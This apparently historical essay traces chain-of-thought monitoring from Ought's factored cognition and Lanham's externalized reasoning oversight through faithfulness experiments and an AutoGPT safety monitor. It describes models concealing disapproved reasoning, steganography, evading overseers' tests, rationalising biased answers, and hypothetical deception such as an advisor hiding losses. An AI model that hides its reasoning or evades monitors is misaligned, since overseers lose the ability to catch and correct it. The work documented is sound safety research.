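Researchers developed scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting to get better answers, and the readable steps were a bonus. A few people concerned with AI safety cared more about the readable steps. They expected AI systems to take on work whose results nobody could easily judge, and they wanted to be able to check how a system had done the work.

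### Small steps and visible thoughts

The earliest of these efforts did not use language models. In 2018, Ought, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, began studying what it called factored cognition, which meant breaking a hard task into many small ones and giving each to a separate worker who does not see the larger problem. A worker might get one paragraph of a long document and one question about it. If every piece is small enough for a person to check, people can in principle check the whole task, even when none of them could have done it alone.

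Ought started with human workers, because the language models of 2018 could not reliably do even the small tasks. In one set of experiments, programmers spent about ten minutes each on a coding problem and left notes for the next person. Dividing up the task is the hard part, because some problems only make sense to someone who can see the whole problem at once.

By 2022, Ought was using models for the small steps. One of its test questions was whether a medical study had used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. A program split the question into sub-questions and recorded the input and output of each, so that a developer could trace a wrong answer to the step that produced it. Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that searches and summarises scientific papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

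The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, wanted to train a single model to show its thinking. In November 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered $200,000 in prizes for the first parts of a dataset and another $1 million for anyone who could produce it at scale. The dataset would consist of text adventures in the style of AI Dungeon, the game in which players had coaxed GPT-3 into doing sums the year before. Writers would supply both the narrator's replies to the player and the narrator's thoughts, such as what the player is probably paying attention to or where the tension in the plot lies. Only the people running the system, not the players, would see these thoughts.

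MIRI hypothesized that training on such stories would make a model easier to understand. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared two months later and removed much of the reason to pay for a long annotated dataset, but it did not show whether the hypothesis was right. A model trained on a narrator's thoughts learns what such thoughts look like, but it might still choose the next line of the story without using them.

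Hendrycks and colleagues approached the problem through the testing of complex systems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a survey of open research problems that included monitoring. According to the Stanford AI Lab retrospective, they argued that tests on a fixed set of cases give little indication of how completely a system has been covered, and gave this as a reason to monitor systems while they run. They added that people can monitor a model better if its outputs "accurately, honestly, and faithfully" represent what it understands. They did not connect this with step-by-step reasoning, which was not yet called "chain of thought." The retrospective nonetheless treats the paper as an origin of chain-of-thought monitoring because it tied monitoring to honest explanation.

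### Process or outcome

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought made the general case for their approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they can understand and supervise those steps directly. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise the whole system end-to-end for the final result.

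One example from Ought (2022) is a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring:

| Type of system | How it learns to advise |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | It tries for whatever decisions look good in hindsight, judged by returns or another long-term measure |
| Process-based | It imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and the supervisor has AI tools for examining them |
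| In between | It imitates decisions that people made beforehand, but an opaque predictor of long-term results picks between options that look about equally good |

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a practical argument and a safety argument. The practical argument was that many important tasks have no outcomes to train on, but a supervisor can still judge whether the reasoning is good. For example, nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, and policy decisions and theoretical research present similar difficulties.

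Their safety argument was that a system trained on an outcome measure may learn to game it, with catastrophic results if the system is powerful enough. For example, the business advisor might learn to hide losses because that improves measured returns as much as avoiding them. A supervisor who approves decisions in advance never rewards the system for concealing a loss, unless the system can make the plan look respectable. The drawback is that the system also gets no credit for a decision that looks foolish beforehand but turns out to be brilliant. This drawback is more serious the further the system is supposed to surpass its supervisors.

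The argument spread quickly among safety researchers. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, took it up in an essay on aligning very advanced AI at short notice. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, Karnofsky cited Stuhlmüller and Byun but had got the idea mainly from the researcher Paul Christiano. Since January 2025 the idea has also been called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", because the system optimises only one step ahead while its supervisor considers the longer term when approving each step. Other laboratories, meanwhile, were soon comparing feedback on steps with feedback on answers in experiments on maths problems.

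### Lanham's proposal

On 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham posted *Externalized reasoning oversight* on LessWrong, a forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI risk. Lanham, a machine-learning engineer by training, was taking part in SERI MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. She proposed forcing a language model to think out loud and overseeing it through that reasoning. She used the term "externalized reasoning" for chains of thought, scratchpads and similar methods. The people she thanked included Kyle McDonell, who in 2021 had described giving GPT-3 "scratch space".

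Lanham mainly wanted to catch models that reason their way to deception or power-seeking. Many safety researchers expect such reasoning because some intermediate aims, like staying switched on or gaining resources, are useful for almost any final goal. An honest model and a deceptive one might give identical answers during testing, but for different reasons. If those reasons had to go through text, an overseer could read them.

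She also thought the timing was good because written reasoning had just helped a model reach 50.3% on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, so developers already had a commercial reason to use it. Most proposals for making models easier to understand, by contrast, required developers to give something up.

For the proposal to work, overseers needed a way to assess whether the written reasoning was authentic, developers had to be able to create models whose reasoning was authentic, and someone or something then had to oversee that reasoning.

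#### Assessing whether the reasoning is authentic

Lanham admitted that "authenticity" was still vague. She wanted it to cover whatever an overseer needs to trust that no reasoning they disapprove of could go undetected. This standard is stricter than requiring the text to contribute to the answer.

Her tests relied on the fact that overseers can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. Suppose a model adding 29 and 57 has written "6, carry 1", and a researcher changes this to "6, carry 0" before the model continues. If the model depends on its text, it should now answer 76. If it still answers 86, it may have worked out the sum without the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Telling these apart would take more tests, which is one reason any single edit is weak evidence.

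Lanham put her list of tests in a separate document and altered the link so that automated programs could not follow it. She wanted to keep the list out of later models' training data, because a model trained on it might find the tests easier to evade. A commenter suggested adding a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that developers can search for to exclude a page from their training data, but warned that it might already be too late.

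She described the tests as qualitative and far from foolproof, and said she had hardly touched the question of what it means for a model to be "actually using" its reasoning. She later moved to Anthropic and worked on better tests. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), her summary of two Anthropic papers, reports that models sometimes ignore their written reasoning, depending on the task and the size of the model.

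#### Creating authentic reasoners

Passing a test is less reassuring if the model could have cheated on it, so Lanham looked for designs and training methods that would make authentic reasoning likely in the first place.

Lanham's simplest idea was to build a model with fewer layers. Such a model could take fewer dependent steps within one forward pass, so it would have to put more of its reasoning into text. It would also be less able to anticipate and evade the overseers' tests. Lanham hoped that longer written reasoning would make up for the lost layers. If it did not, the model would be worse than its competitors, and developers would have little reason to use it.

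Another proposal adapted a method for removing information from a network's internal states. Partway through the model's reasoning, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the final answer from those states. Training penalises the model whenever the adversary succeeds. The model should learn not to settle on its answer early, and so depend more on the steps it has yet to write.

Lanham called this far from a complete solution, partly because the training might not carry over to other kinds of input. Also, if the adversary fails to find an answer, the model might not have reached one yet, or it might now store the answer in a form the adversary cannot read. Even if the model has not settled on an answer, something it never mentions could influence its reasoning, like a patient's sex in the diagnoses described earlier.

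She also saw promise in selection-inference, a DeepMind method that splits reasoning between separate prompts. The model picks out a few relevant facts in response to one prompt, then draws a conclusion from those facts alone in response to another. Since no single prompt contains the whole argument, the model has less chance to steer a long chain of reasoning towards a conclusion it has already reached. The method is similar to Ought's factored cognition.

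Fewer researchers have pursued this part of the proposal than the tests. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a later and similar research proposal, says that much work addresses unfaithful reasoning and keeping training pressure off the chain of thought, but comparatively little addresses how to prevent a shift to "neuralese", its word for latent reasoning. It suggests this may be because researchers are unsure what technical work could help.

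#### Overseeing the reasoning

Lanham thought that if a deployed model's reasoning were authentic, automated tools could scan it for signs of deception or power-seeking before the model acted, then block the action and raise an alarm. She thought these tools could be simpler than the model itself. That is plausible when the model states a plan openly, since recognising a plan to deceive someone takes less skill than devising it, but less so when the danger lies in a technical detail that the tool can't follow.

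Developers could also train the model to reason acceptably by having people rate its reasoning and making highly rated reasoning more likely. Lanham proposed this option but was wary of it, because the training might teach the model to conceal thoughts that people disapprove of, or to use steganography, which means hiding a message inside text that looks innocent.

The two uses partly conflict. A filter is useful only while bad reasoning remains visible, and training against bad reasoning may hide it. A developer whose filter keeps raising alarms will still want to train the behaviour away. Lanham identified this problem but did not give a rule for how much such training is safe.

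The filter was the first part that others put into practice. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, from November 2023, Naihin and colleagues built a monitor for AutoGPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. The monitor read the agent's written "thoughts" along with its actions, and seeing the thoughts made it better at catching unsafe behaviour, including writing unsafe code. The Stanford AI Lab considers this the first demonstration of chain-of-thought monitoring, though it credits Lanham with developing the idea in 2022.

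In August 2022, hardly anyone was working on externalized reasoning oversight. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview of the field from that month, lists it as roughly one person's project, aimed at the problem of deception. The overview also lists "ERO", presumably the same idea, among DeepMind's approaches.

### Thoughts the model never has

Lanham's post drew a long discussion, and several of the objections raised there have stayed relevant. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that an AI system could do enormous harm without ever thinking about harm. He pointed out that people have driven many species to extinction, and guessed that in over 99% of cases they were not trying to. The animals died as a side effect of clearing a forest or spraying a pesticide. An AI system carrying out a huge project might treat people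 the same way. Its reasoning would contain no plan to kill anyone, so an overseer would have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan without the text pointing to them.

An overseer could ask the model to consider whether its plan would kill people. Wentworth replied that this would fix only one of countless problems, and that overseers will not think of every question in advance. Nine days later, he used this point as the title of another post, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022).

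Lanham did not dispute this. In a LessWrong reply, collected in *All of tamera's Comments + Replies*, she said that she was addressing models that reason in ways people would not approve of, and that many other dangers would remain even if her research succeeded completely. That answers the objection as far as her own aims go. It also means that a clean chain of thought shows only that the model did not write down a bad motive for a plan, and is no evidence that the plan is safe.

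Another commenter defended more of the idea, suggesting that overseers could use many models, some small and all trained differently, to look for harmful side effects in each other's plans. These models might conspire, but they would have to do so through readable text. They could hide messages in the text, although it is unclear how models with different weights would agree on a code. They could also conspire openly and rely on the volume of text to escape notice, but smaller models could help people search it.

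Wentworth thought a bigger difficulty than conspiracy was that asking an AI system which questions to ask amounts to asking it what people should do, and its answer is useful only if its values are already good. Human raters cannot reliably train in those values, because they make systematic mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Simply penalising the bad thoughts they find does not work either, because it also rewards the model for making its thoughts harder to interpret. Another commenter hoped that training on many varied examples would lead a model to care about people in general, and that externalized reasoning would let training act on the model's thinking as well as its behaviour. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of working.

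Wentworth and Lanham disagreed partly about what a safety method should have to achieve. Wentworth judged the proposal by whether it could make a very powerful AI system safe, and it clearly falls short of that standard. Lanham was offering a way to detect one kind of failure. A monitor that catches a model planning to deceive its users is worth having even if it misses a different disaster, as long as nobody assumes the model is safe because the monitor raised no alarm.

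### Rationalisation and the limits of testing

One commenter doubted that authenticity was achievable, because people don't achieve it either. Even in private thought, they often make up respectable reasons for decisions they have already made on other grounds. A language model trained on human writing might do the same.

Lanham answered that her tests should catch reasoning that is not responsible for the conclusion, and that even if they missed some, the way developers had built or prompted the model might provide another kind of assurance, as with selection-inference. She was right that researchers have an advantage they lack with people, since they can rerun a model from the middle of its reasoning with one sentence changed, as often as they like. But this helps least with the human habit that the commenter described. A model could reach its decision through a bias, write a justification,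 and then use that justification to produce its answer. Changing the text would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the test as authentic.

A related objection was that fully assessing authenticity may be as hard as interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. To know that the text omits nothing important, an overseer seems to need another way to find out what the model was thinking. The commenter compared this to eliciting latent knowledge, the unsolved problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. If assessing authenticity is that hard, Lanham's first condition contains most of the problem her proposal was meant to avoid.

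Lanham had already expected the tests to develop through a contest between people who propose methods and people who try to break them, as in the original report on eliciting latent knowledge. By 2023, she had made a more modest proposal, that overseers should measure faithfulness on a particular task and refuse to rely on the chain of thought there if faithfulness is too low. This makes the research possible without first solving interpretability, but it gives no complete guarantee, because overseers remain exposed to any unfaithfulness that their measurements do not detect.

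### What explaining costs

Many decisions are easier to make than to justify, and one commenter called the resulting disadvantage a "legibility penalty". *Limits to legibility*, an essay on why transparent reasoning is sometimes hard, uses the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo's search through possible moves is easy to present as an argument because it is a sequence of board positions. But AlphaGo also relies on a neural network to evaluate the positions, and those evaluations can't be laid out as a similar sequence of steps. A version of AlphaGo that had to put every evaluation into words would presumably play worse.

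The objection challenged a condition Lanham considered necessary, that the models be reasonably competitive. Another commenter agreed with it, adding that understandable components such as a chain of thought might improve the best systems for a while, but that larger systems trained end to end had tended to win in the long run. The same commenter saw one way around the problem, because mathematics and programming suit explicit reasoning, and so much of the economy runs on text and computers that progress in such areas might be enough to transform it. A system controlling a nuclear-fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain each adjustment in English, but language models were not making their progress in physical control.

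The optimists have been largely right on this point so far. Written reasoning turned out to help most in mathematics and code, and in 2024 developers began training models to produce far more of it. Lanham became less confident after publishing. She worried that a new technique might let models vary their amount of computation just as flexibly without leaving a readable record, though she still thought a few people should prepare for the case in which chains of thought remained standard.

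Commenters also had a smaller dispute about whether imitating human reasoning would hold models back. One argued that a person's written argument usually draws on one person's knowledge, so a model trained on such arguments might fail to combine what it knows about two distant subjects. Another suggested prompting the model to write a debate between an economist and a historian. The first replied that the model would then combine their knowledge only as well as an economist and a historian would, which is a limitation because people are not very good at learning from each other's fields.

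### Drift, and how Ought meant to avoid it

The same commenter argued that training a model with rewards for correct conclusions would encourage it to move away from ordinary language. This now looks like the most far-sighted objection in the discussion. Human prose is not an especially efficient way to store intermediate results, so the model would do better by packing more information into each token. It might also need to express things people have no words for, such as the many faint correlations language models pick up from their data.

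Developers can penalise a model for writing text that is statistically unlike human text. The commenter warned that the text might then only look like human reasoning. An ordinary English phrase could come to stand for something else in the model's reasoning. Nye's group had already named reinforcement learning on correct answers as their next step, and developers later trained reasoning models in broadly this way.

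A member of Ought also joined the discussion and called Lanham's direction promising. Ought wanted reasoning that was at least as good as the results of end-to-end systems and was authentic, which it defined as legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. The main difference was that Ought ruled out training that optimised the whole reasoning process for its results, a possibility Lanham's proposal left open. Ought relied on factored cognition instead.

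Dividing the work addresses completeness directly by limiting the information each step receives. In the medical example, a step that only converts a laboratory value into familiar units doesn't receive the patient's sex, so the patient's sex can't influence it. In a single chain of thought, the model can use the entire case at every token, so an overseer has to infer from tests which facts it used. Ought also expected division to scale better to complex tasks than an ever-longer chain of thought.

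In Ought's approach, each small step still takes place inside a model, so overseers can check what goes in and out without knowing what happens in between. People or programs must also decide in advance how to divide the task. A system trained end to end can find a better division or do without one, so it was likely to be more capable. Lanham was open to such training, so her proposal could apply to the models that developers were going to build. This also made the proposal vulnerable to drift, which Ought's approach largely avoided.

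### Translucent thoughts

Whether readable reasoning can protect against dangerous AI depends on what the first dangerous systems are like. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses* (March 2023), AI safety researcher Fabien Roger described a possible future in which the first artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, has a few properties that would make this protection easier.

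Roger supposed that such a system would be a language model that had learned mostly by predicting text, with comparatively little training afterwards. It would be poor at complicated strategic planning within a single forward pass, so it would have to do that planning in writing. It would write in more or less ordinary language, since nothing in its training would have pushed it far from the text it learned from. Its thoughts would then be translucent, meaning that an overseer would see enough of them to notice a long and dangerous plan, though not everything.

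If all of this held, overseers would not need to understand the model's internal numbers to prevent the worst outcomes. Weaker models, which are less likely to be dangerous themselves, could read the reasoning and flag plans to deceive or escape. Researchers could concentrate on how a model might evade such a reader, especially through hidden codes, and developers would have a reason to avoid any training that encourages evasion. Measuring how much a model can plan without writing would also become important, because the scheme fails if a model can plan to deceive or escape that way.

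Overseeing a model by its written reasoning requires both hypotheses to be true. A model that can plan well in a single pass can leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, even if it writes in plain English. A model that cannot plan this way is still hard to oversee if it has developed its own shorthand. Roger gave about a 20% chance that both hypotheses would hold if artificial general intelligence arrived before 2030, and argued that this was enough to justify preparing for that future.

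Reasoning models have since weakened the assumption of little further training, because they undergo long reinforcement learning. The assumption about planning has held up better. Ward and colleagues estimated a limit of a few minutes of thought for GPT-5.5 without written reasoning. They used questions with definite answers rather than exercises in strategy, but the estimate suggests that a model would still have to write out its reasoning to make a plan that requires hours of thought, at least until the limit rises much further.

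## Tests of whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning, 2023 and 2024

To oversee a model by its written reasoning, people need to know whether that reasoning is authentic. Authenticity was the first of Lanham's three conditions in 2022, and larger experiments on it began in 2023. Researchers could not compare the text directly with the computation inside the model, so they altered the question or the reasoning and checked how this affected the answer.

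### Biased questions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues altered the prompts they gave to models such as Anthropic's Claude 1.0. Each prompt contained a few multiple-choice questions with worked answers, followed by a new question. In one experiment, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every worked example was (A). If a model then chooses (A) for the new question because of this pattern, a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

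The models instead argued for (A) on other grounds. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a slightly later Claude model in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 they report for the original experiment, possibly because they used different questions. They also report that essentially none of the explanations either group read mentioned the pattern.

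A user's opinion had a stronger effect. When Radhakrishnan's group added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with a chain of thought, more than the 16.6 points it fell when the model answered directly. The group never saw a chain of thought mention the user's opinion.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-3.5 with nine kinds of bias. For one, they put a black square beside the right answer in each example and beside a wrong option in the new question. The model chose that wrong option 52 percentage points more often. The group, which included Turpin, read 1,040 biased answers from GPT-3.5 and two retrained versions of it. For most kinds of bias, none of the explanations mentioned the bias. GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggestion in 4% of cases, and a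 faulty argument in the prompt at the same rate.

The models also changed their reasoning to fit the bias. In one example, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it argued that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. A reader who saw only the second argument would have little reason to suspect the prompt. On a set of exam questions, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the answer.

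Chua's group then trained the model to respond to biased prompts with the reasoning it had written for unbiased ones. Training only on prompts biased by users' suggestions reduced that bias by 86% on new tasks, and the other eight biases by an average of 37%. The training did not make the model more candid. In the answers the group read, it no longer mentioned users' suggestions at all.

### Damaging the reasoning

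In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (July 2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic altered a model's written reasoning while keeping the question the same. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight collections of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long.

One question states that 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own a television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four. It asks what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. The group had four ways of altering such a chain:

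| Alteration | How it works | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The model has to answer after none, one, two or more of its sentences | If it already gives its final answer, it did not need the remaining sentences |
| Insert a mistake | A second model rewrites one sentence, for example turning 24% into 20%, and the first model continues from there | If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its text |
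| Reword it | A second model, which has not seen the question, paraphrases the opening sentences, and the first model continues | If accuracy falls, the exact wording carried something useful |
| Replace it with filler | The model sees only rows of dots where the reasoning was | If accuracy is better than with no reasoning, the extra computation helps without the words |

In the television example, the mistake did change the answer. The model calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

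Rewording barely changed accuracy on nearly all the tasks, and filler did not improve it. Lanham and colleagues tried filler as long as the longest chain of thought for each question, much longer than the rows of dots in Wei's experiment. So these models seemed to benefit from the content of the text.

How much the models relied on their written reasoning depended heavily on the task. The last two columns of the table below summarise how readily the answer changed when the group cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

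| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic from a civil-service exam (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
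| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied most on its written reasoning in the algebra problems, which Ling's group had collected in 2017. The chain of thought changed its answer more than 60% of the time on these problems, compared with less than 10% for the three science collections. The model could answer most of the science questions without reasoning, so its text may have reported an answer it had already reached. A model can still rely on its reasoning when the gain in accuracy is small. On the logic questions, reasoning added only about one point, yet the model relied on it more than it did on any other task except algebra.

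Larger models often relied less on their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues measured how often a chain of thought changed the answer in models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tasks, it changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. In a similar test on sums with two to sixteen numbers, reliance was also lower in larger models and on easier sums. The group suggested choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning matters, but this is difficult for a developer whose hardest work needs the most capable model.

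Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They noticed that small models often give the same answer with and without reasoning because they favour one letter, whatever the question. To correct for this, they divided the rate of unchanged answers by how often a model chose the same letter when they shuffled the options. Small models then looked much less unfaithful, but in the Llama 2 family the larger models still relied less on their written reasoning than the smaller ones.

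A model's accuracy also accounted for about 74% of the variation in its corrected score. This may be because a model that gets a question right both with and without reasoning has given the same answer twice. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the score measured faithfulness, and it may mostly measure which questions are easy for a model.

Lanham's group acknowledged that they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check their tests against. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic behavioural tests with human judgements instead. The tests could distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning to some extent when the model's answer was right, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong. Of the reasoning that people had marked as unfaithful, 69% came with wrong answers. A language model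 judging the reasoning did better, although it too was less reliable on wrong answers.

### Splitting up the question

Radhakrishnan's group tried to make reasoning more faithful by splitting questions into parts, much as Ought had proposed. When asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, their model first wrote two questions about when each band formed. It answered these in separate prompts, without the original question, and got 1996 and 2004. A final prompt gave it the original question and both dates, and it answered yes. The group called this method factored decomposition.

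They also tested a milder version, in which the model wrote the smaller questions and their answers in a single text and could see the original question throughout. These are the averages over four collections of questions:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake (%) | Accuracy lost to biased prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples without reasoning | 79.7 | not applicable | 10.5 |
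| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Smaller questions in one text | 85.6 | 28.7 | 16.0 |
| Smaller questions in separate prompts | 81.8 | 33.6 | 3.6 |

Separate prompts made the answer depend much more on the text and much less on the biases, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with a chain of thought, a loss of two-thirds of what the chain of thought had added. Keeping everything in one text barely reduced accuracy but made the model more susceptible to bias, so a question-and-answer format alone was not enough.

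Even separate prompts did not fully remove the user's influence. In the final step, the model sees the original question again, including any opinion from the user, and can disregard the smaller answers. A user's wrong suggestion still lowered the accuracy of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' best method by 9.2 points. The results support Ought's idea that restricting what each step can see makes reasoning more trustworthy, and they measure how much performance is lost by doing so, at least for one model and fairly simple questions.

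### Meanings a reader would miss

A model could rely completely on its written reasoning and still mislead a reader if the text carries a second meaning. For example, a writer who chooses between two equally natural words at twenty points in a paragraph can encode any of about a million messages, and someone reading for the ordinary meaning would not notice. A chain of thought might therefore appear to give one reason for an answer while encoding another.

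Lanham and colleagues suggested that training could produce such a code without anyone intending it, by favouring short responses or penalising certain content.

Their rewording test was partly a check for this, and found no sign that hidden information was improving accuracy. But it could miss a message that had no effect on accuracy, or one that depended on which facts the model mentioned rather than how it phrased them. Later in 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt published a paper on the possibility of hidden reasoning.

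### Was unfaithfulness overstated?

By 2024, some researchers had come to treat written reasoning as untrustworthy in general. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), arguing that nobody knows how a model actually reaches an answer, so the experiments use an easier test. They check whether the answer depends on anything besides the written reasoning, which is only loosely related to faithfulness. On an easy question, a model may work out the answer immediately and then describe its reasoning accurately, even though it didn't need the description to reach the answer.

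The post compares inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning to a psychology experiment. An experimenter asks you what language people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control for the last word. If you say "French", you are right, but the experimenter records you as unfaithful. Larger models know more of the answers, so they might seem less faithful for the same reason.

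This is a good objection to the test that inserts mistakes. Lanham's group had itself suggested that larger models rely less on reasoning because they can often answer without it, and Bentham's finding about accuracy also fits. The objection is weaker against the test that cuts the reasoning short, because that test doesn't make the model say anything false. Even there, an early answer may just mean that the question was easy.

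This argument fails against Turpin's experiments, where a model can reverse its reasoning to suit the bias, as the oil-spill example shows. nostalgebraist's post originally described the reasoning as staying roughly the same while the answer changed, as though the model had merely left out one influence, as people often do. A later note in the post withdraws this account as confused but keeps the overall conclusion. When a model leaves out one of several reasons, an overseer still learns some true ones, but reversed reasoning gives reasons that the model would not have offered without the bias.

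Models' written reasoning can also be unfaithful when researchers haven't planted a bias. In a workshop version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes said yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of question pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek R1 5.3%.

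Tests can also give conflicting results for the same text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that, for some models, more than half of the chains flagged as unfaithful by a test with planted hints were faithful according to other tests. One of those other tests was a version of the filler test, which counts reasoning as faithful if replacing it with three dots changes the answer. This gives nostalgebraist only some support, because an answer can depend on a rationalisation.

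The post's comparison between reading a chain of thought and other ways of studying a model is a stronger argument. Researchers would be delighted with a tool that described part of a network's computation in plain English without making the network perform worse, even if the descriptions were sometimes wrong. They already accept similar faults in existing tools. For example, when they alter one internal component, a later one may compensate, so the output doesn't change as expected, but they don't conclude that studying the components is useless.

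The experiments do not justify ignoring what a model writes, but they show problems beyond harmless omissions. Some researchers also trusted written reasoning too much. *CoT Is Not Explainability* found that 16 of 42 recent papers on medical AI that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, as did 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

### A monitor for AutoGPT

Most of these experiments concerned the reasons for an answer to an exam question. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (November 2023), Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues instead tried to catch harmful actions. They wanted to test AutoGPT on the open internet, where it could delete files or send private data to a website. Before each such action, a monitor based on GPT-3.5 read the agent's written "thoughts" and the proposed command, and scored their safety from 0 to 100. If the score was too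 low, the monitor stopped the test.

The group had 1,965 outputs from AutoGPT's attempts at 29 tasks, such as fixing a typo in a program or looking up a company's revenue. They read 100 at random and found one that had strayed from its task and none that were unsafe. Because bad outputs were so rare, they wrote 57 themselves, 30 unsafe and 27 off-task, and mixed them in. The monitor flagged 98.3% of the bad outputs in the test set, and 82.1% of its flags were correct.

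These results probably overstate how well the monitor works. Bad outputs made up 30% of the data, but there were only 57 different ones, so each appeared about ten times on average. The researchers also tuned and tested the monitor on data drawn from the same 57. Some were also easy to spot. In one, the agent's task is to create a few text files, but in its thoughts it proposes adding "a useful alias" to the user's settings. In its plan it calls the same alias "malicious", which a model trying to hide its aim would be very unlikely to do. The code would make a common command delete the user's files.

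The Stanford AI Lab credits the thoughts with making the monitor more effective, but Naihin and colleagues never ran the monitor on the actions alone, so how much the reasoning contributed is unknown. When they removed the agent's previous output, which contained both thoughts and an action, the share of correct flags fell from 82.1% to 77.4%. The paper still shows that a monitor can read an agent's reasoning and stop the agent before it acts, which makes the paper a reasonable candidate for the first demonstration of chain-of-thought monitoring.

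In an appendix, the group suggested using such a monitor to train agents, with a heavier penalty for deleting a user's files than for failing a task. They did not discuss Lanham's earlier warning that training against bad reasoning might teach a model to hide it.

### Why monitoring work paused

According to the Stanford AI Lab, work on chain-of-thought monitoring then largely stopped until March 2025. The lab suggests that the work had to wait for models like OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, because researchers had not considered written reasoning critical to unsafe behaviour. It gives two signs of this view. A well-known December 2023 paper on using untrusted models as monitors looked at cheating on software tests but did not monitor chains of thought. Six days after the o1 announcement, *To CoT or not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported that chain-of-thought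 prompting was of little use for most kinds of task.

Sprague's group collected 1,218 comparisons between direct answers and chains of thought from 110 papers. Chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 points on logic. Across all other categories, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The group also tested 14 models on 20 collections of questions and found similar results. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

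To find out why, the group separated planning from execution. A model first turned a problem into a short program, then either gave the answer directly, worked through the program in writing, or had a computer run it. Having a plan accounted for some of the improvement, but most of it came from carrying out the steps, which the computer usually did best.

This was discouraging for overseers, because if models need written reasoning mainly for calculation, they may not need it to decide to mislead a user. But Sprague and colleagues measured accuracy, and Lanham's results on logic questions had already shown that a model can rely on its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate. Sprague and colleagues also largely left out long-term planning, where a model is most likely to need to write down a harmful scheme.

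Their paper came out too late to have caused a pause that began in 2023. The Stanford AI Lab cites it only as a sign of the mood and adds that the published record can't settle the matter. Naihin's data also suggest a simpler reason. The agents of 2023 did very little that a monitor needed to catch, so researchers had to write the misbehaviour themselves.

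## Rewarding the steps or rewarding the answer, 2022 to 2024

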